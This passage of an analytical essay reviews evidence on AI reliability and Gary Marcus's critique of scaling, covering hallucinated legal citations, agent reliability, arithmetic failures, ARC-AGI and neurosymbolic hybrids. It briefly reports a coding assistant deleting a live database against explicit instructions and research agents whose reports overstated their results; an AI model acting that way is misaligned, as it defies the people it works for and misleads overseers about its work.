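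Moderators and journals also failed to catch most of the errors. The audit estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent citations submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check references. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the fake citations remained in the journal version. Nobody has published an audit on this scale of papers from late 2026, which would show whether better models have reversed the trend.

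### Courts and consultancies

Lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases their opponents cite, so courts catch errors that journals miss. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in cases where someone relied on hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 in May 2026. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November. But the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

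This is the best sign so far that improvements in models are reducing errors in real use, though the most recent figures may still rise. The database grew by 879 cases between May and November, which seems to be more than the quarterly counts for those months add up to, so Charlotin is probably still adding older cases. In Britain, trackers kept by the barrister Matthew Lee show no similar improvement. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 eight weeks later. Some of that growth may come from judges and reporters looking harder.

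UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 60% of the 1,058 American cases recorded by June 2026 involved people representing themselves. Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in an analysis for Stanford Law School, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that such people depend on free or low-cost tools. Testing a company's best model may therefore reveal little about the errors they see.

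Professionals make these mistakes too. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarizes a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search that found at least 25 affected cases in published judgments from 2026. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. A senior crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes the Guardian's understanding that the case came from an AI answer during an internet search. Someone who finds a case this way may not have meant to use a chatbot.

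Legal research products that look up documents before answering reduce hallucination but do not eliminate it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products. Counts of nonexistent cases also leave out briefs that misstate the law without citing a fake case. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place.

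Consultancies have sold or published similar errors. Deloitte Australia repaid part of its fee for a 2025 government report that contained invented references. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) lists such refunds among the costs that AI errors impose on other people. In June 2026 a KPMG report about AI was found to contain many hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026). These cases don't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many reports the two firms produced with AI that had no such errors.

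### Chatbots as a source of news and public information

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%. The 45% figure includes answers with poor sourcing or missing context, so it is not a hallucination rate.

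The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since tested whether chatbots' answers stay right from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But some answers gave outdated figures as current, or stated a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases a model gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which someone who asks only once has no way of noticing.

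### Reliability over long tasks

Inconsistency matters more when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps such as searching, editing files or making bookings. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

This calculation treats every error as final, but a coding agent can run tests, see that a change has broken something and try again. If it finds and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. Repair works less well when nothing signals the mistake, as when an agent books the wrong date and receives a normal confirmation. Some errors can't be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser,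 Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Rabanser and colleagues proposed twelve measures of reliability under four headings borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail on purpose.

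| Quality | What the researchers measured | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already cope with failures and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | Better match; mixed results at separating successes from failures |
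| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

The score for consistency of outcome is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. The measure is meant to be separate from accuracy, so an agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds four times in five on every task scores only 0.36.

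The study found that overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. This is some of the best evidence for Marcus's view that more capable models are not automatically more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. But other aspects of reliability, including calibration, robustness and safety, generally improved with size.

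In the overall score, an agent also loses consistency points for some differences that users may not mind, such as reaching the right answer by a different route each time. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the trend may have changed with GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

How much consistency a user needs depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate can be good enough as an assistant, but should not act alone if nobody can predict which 10% of cases it will fail. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers could review the output before using it.

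### Driving and radiology

The essay's high-stakes examples were driving and radiology. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo made the comparison itself, but on average safety the result is strong evidence against the pessimism of 2022.

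Waymo's driverless cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Human drivers also enter closures by mistake, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so many of them may make the same mistake.

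Waymo's success comes from more than scaling. Its cars use large neural networks, and its researchers have found that traffic prediction improves with computation much as text prediction does. But the cars also rely on lidar (laser sensors), radar, detailed maps, extensive training in simulation, and a separate onboard check on the path the network plans. Marcus could cite that check as support for hybrid systems. Measuring its contribution would require crash figures for the same cars without it, which Waymo has not published.

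In radiology, AI mostly assists doctors. In Sweden's MASAI breast cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted the scans by risk so that most needed one radiologist instead of the usual two. It also marked suspicious areas. The Lancet Digital Health reported in 2025 that radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the group screened with AI, with 44% fewer readings. The software was a specialized image-recognition system, not a scaled-up language model, and a radiologist still read every scan.

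## New combinations and unfamiliar problems

A car that drives well on ordinary roads but goes wrong at a construction closure fits Marcus's old argument that neural networks interpolate well but extrapolate badly. In Communications of the ACM, he backed up his 1998 experiments with a 1999 study in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated in a way that standard networks of the time could not. He wrote in his Nautilus essay that rules are different because they apply "independently of any similarity to known examples".

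### Multiplying longer numbers

Long multiplication shows what he means. Number the columns of the answer from the right, starting at 0. Column *k* collects every product of a digit from one number and a digit from the other whose positions add up to *k*. For 47 × 36:

- Column 0 is 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
- Column 1 is 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45, and the carry makes 49. Write 9 and carry 4.
- Column 2 is 4 × 3 = 12, and the carry makes 16. Write 16.

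The answer is 1,692. The digits are variables in this procedure, so a short program that follows it can multiply numbers of any length. A network that has only learned to match short problems with likely answers may not work on longer ones.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. To see whether examples would help, they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps did not fix this, and neither did two much longer training runs that together cost $90,000.

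GPT-3 seemed to be matching patterns. In multiplication, the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and their first digits give a good guess at the product's first digit. The models learned both shortcuts. On one problem size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came with working that contained a mistake.

The middle digits are harder. In a four-digit by four-digit problem, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained networks on problems of this size. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed below 1%, even in a 12-layer network. A two-layer network reached 100% when the researchers first showed it the intermediate steps and then gradually removed them. The researchers found that this network's early calculations stored the products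 of digit pairs and its later ones retrieved them.

So a network with no added rules learned to multiply, and the training method mattered more than size, although another team's model with 2 billion parameters did reach 95%. But Bai and colleagues tested the network on problems of the length it had trained on, so their result is not evidence that it could extrapolate to longer ones. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the usual practice of writing the problem as a single line. With the digit products laid out in a grid, 321 parameters are enough. Marcus could fairly reply that whoever chose the grid supplied part of the rule.

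More recent models write out their reasoning before answering. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on arithmetic problems with up to ten digits, in base 10 and in base 7, where the digits run from 0 to 6 and a column carries at seven. Within 32 attempts at each problem, the models solved every base-10 addition but failed to solve an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplications. The procedure is the same in both bases, so a system that had fully grasped it should not do so much worse in the unfamiliar one.

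That is good evidence for Marcus, though these were fairly small models and each attempt had a length limit. It also shows how far ability and reliability can differ. One 14-billion-parameter model solved 14% of six-digit base-7 multiplications on its first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that small models with only pre-training did something between following rules and guessing. When a digit on the right-hand side of their answer was wrong, it was usually still correctly odd or even.

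Dziri and colleagues also proved that when a model rarely recovers from errors, they compound in these tasks, as they do for agents. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that checks each step and retries the ones that fail. Half of all attempts at a step fail the check, yet the system succeeds at a 100-step task more than 95% of the time, with fewer than 200 attempts on average. This works only if at most one accepted step in 5,000 is wrong. Retrying cannot make up for a poor checker. For arithmetic and logic, the best checkers are often symbolic programs.

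### Reversed facts and irrelevant details

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a simpler failure. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts with the name first, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The largest model named the right person 0% of the time, compared with 96.7% when the training sentences put the description first. The failure appeared at every size they tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

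The models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so their trouble was with retrieving facts learned in training, not with the logic of "A is B". The training method again made a large difference. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, against 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training on text both forwards and backwards. Queen and Zou found that the reversal curse and failures to combine two separately learned facts had weakened but not disappeared in newer models.

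In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Most models' scores fell, though GPT-4o's hardly changed. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores more. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Such details lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 percentage points and that of the reasoning model o1-preview by about 17. Reasoning training probably helped, but 17 points is still a large drop on grade-school arithmetic.

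### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by several of the same researchers, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Marcus called the result "pretty devastating" and reported that Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never with eight. Mirzadeh told him that giving the models the solution procedure had not helped.

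A reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the largest versions of the puzzles needed more output than the models could produce, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismissed the reply as an AI-generated, error-ridden joke. But the second objection is correct whoever wrote it. Six pairs of people cannot cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat for three, and Apple had counted failures on these puzzles against the models.

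Output limits are a good explanation for some of the Hanoi failures too. Solving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767, far too many to list. But eight discs need only 255, so output limits don't explain the collapse there. Random slips don't explain it either. If a model completes the 127 moves for seven discs 80% of the time and slips at the same rate afterwards, it should complete 255 moves about 64% of the time, not almost never. Some models may have stopped listing moves by choice, since the reply cites one that wrote that it would stop to keep its answer short.

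Later work supports Marcus's remedy more than his pessimism. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, took a vote among repeated answers, and used ordinary code to track the discs. The model could do each step but needed this outside help to do all of them reliably.

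Marcus also cites a 2026 robotics study from Tufts University that compared neural networks with a hybrid that had a symbolic planner. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the better network 34%. On an unseen four-block version, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both networks failed. This comes close to testing the remedy Marcus proposes, although he concedes that the researchers built the hybrid for this particular job.

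### Progress on problems without known answers

The best evidence against Marcus's pessimism comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests designed to resist memorization. In the second version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on this version in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

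The third version consists of games without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal. When it appeared in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game and that leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

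People coped with the new format immediately and models did not, as Marcus would expect. But the models closed most of the gap within eight months, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit on neural networks. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would explain some of the improvement, but the models still had to solve games they had not seen.

The essay's example of an unfamiliar environment was NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. In a 2021 competition, a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entry by three to one. Marcus thought it won because nobody can memorize the dungeons. But its programmers had also written in a great deal of knowledge about NetHack, so it was handling new dungeons in a familiar game. In the 2024 test *BALROG*, the best language model averaged under 2% progress through the game. That result predates all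 the current models, so ARC-AGI-3 is a better guide to how they handle unfamiliar games.

AI has also solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A well-chosen square grid gives more, because the same distance can occur in several directions. For example, moving 5 squares across covers the same distance as moving 3 across and 4 up. Erdős showed that the grid's total grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed *δ* above 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*¹⁺ᵟ once *n* is large enough.

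In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It used number systems with a richer structure than the grid to show that for some fixed *δ* there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more than *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The model could not have memorized the answer, because the accepted guess was wrong. It combined known methods in a new way, an ability the multiplication studies suggested was missing. But one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail, and experts had to check the result before anyone could rely on it.

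Models do much worse on research problems whose answers cannot be checked quickly. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though the method was not new to them. In an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original researchers rejected both results.

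### Whether hybrids deserve the credit

Marcus accepts that AI has improved since 2022 and argues that symbols are the reason. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Marcus (2026) wrote in May that such systems had shown the substance of his essay to be "100% correct".

Marcus first claims that Claude Code is the biggest advance since the first language models, which is a reasonable judgment. He then argues that it is a hybrid. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* cites leaked source code that includes a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus (2026) later counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. Claude Code runs rules and programs while it works, so it counts as a hybrid even under a strict definition.

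The weak step in Marcus's argument is his claim that "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic. Half a million lines of code show that the symbolic part is large, not that it caused the improvement, since almost any software product contains many rules. Finding the cause would require testing different models with the same surrounding code, then testing different surrounding code with the same model.

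ARC-AGI-3 allows a rough version of that comparison. On the standard setup, newer models raised the best score from under 1% to 79%. Adapting the setup without changing the model raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3% to 100%. Most of the progress came from better models, and the adaptations need not be symbolic rules of the kind Marcus favors.

Finally, he claims that the essay recommended systems like Claude Code. The essay did call for hybrids, but it expected symbols to do much of the reasoning. In Claude Code, the network plans the work and writes the programs, and the symbolic tools run them. Marcus calls the symbolic code "a mess" and says the system still makes plenty of mistakes.

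Cases without tools are a better test of whether symbols are necessary. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two hybrid systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in a formal language so that a program could check each step. Together they scored 28 points out of 42 and took up to three days on some problems. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. OpenAI said that its model had used no tools. The problems differed between the two years, but by 2025 a language model could clearly reach gold-medal level without a proof checker.

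Three months before those results, Marcus had cited a study in which models did very poorly on Olympiad problems and often could not tell sound reasoning from flawed. He was right about the models of April 2025, but their weakness was temporary.

Proof checkers still help people trust a model's proofs. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, an old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The checkers provided certainty about an argument the model had already found. AlphaProof used its checker as part of the search, so Marcus has a much stronger claim to AlphaProof's success.

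Neither symbols nor scale explains all the progress. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment, rewarding a model for correct answers raised its score on a hard American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0% without changing its size. In 2025 Marcus quoted the machine-learning writer Andriy Burkov's remark that Llama 4, with 2 trillion parameters, was no better than smaller reasoning models. Reasoning training also uses a great deal of computation, so more resources still help. But the change in method supports Marcus's narrow claim that pure scaling would not be enough, not the broader claim that networks need symbols.

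*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, an academic paper by Vaishak Belle and Marcus, makes the same case for hybrids. It argues against the view that "scaling is all you need" and cites continuing problems with reliable reasoning. The computer scientist Richard Sutton disagrees. He has long argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat knowledge built in by hand, and he told Nature, in an article republished by Scientific American, that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

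A small experiment suggests that both are partly right. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with a neural system, it reached 31.53% in a contest with limited computing power. The symbolic program was cheap and useful there, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% is about three times the combined system's score.

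In May 2026, replying to a joke about the supposed wall, Marcus (2026) wrote that neurosymbolic AI "is saving deep learning from hitting the wall". This view lets him cite failures as evidence of the wall and credit successes to neurosymbolic AI. Results from models without tools, such as the 2025 Olympiad scores, are among the few that could count against his view.

### Whether developers only patch known failures

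Another objection is that developers fix the examples critics publish but leave the underlying weakness in place. Since GPT-3's answers to Davis and Marcus changed with the wording of the prompt, a correct answer to one famous example proves little. A reader of Marcus's article on Apple's puzzles said that a chatbot had solved the Tower of Hanoi with nine discs, but wondered whether OpenAI had adjusted it to do so. The reader also found that the chatbot succeeded at quiet times of day but not at busy ones.

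Newly written problems are a fairer test. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote a set of grade-school problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones, but the leading models scored almost as well on the new set. Patching individual examples cannot explain that result, or the successes on the Olympiad, which uses new problems every year, and on Erdős's question, which had no correct answer to copy.

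Developers could still be fixing weaknesses one category of problem at a time, by training on thousands of grid puzzles or games after a new test exposes a weakness. This produces real ability, and for many users it is enough, but it doesn't show how a model will do on the next category. The best evidence for that is how models score on the day a new kind of test appears, before any developer can train for it, and on ARC-AGI-3 those scores were under 1%.
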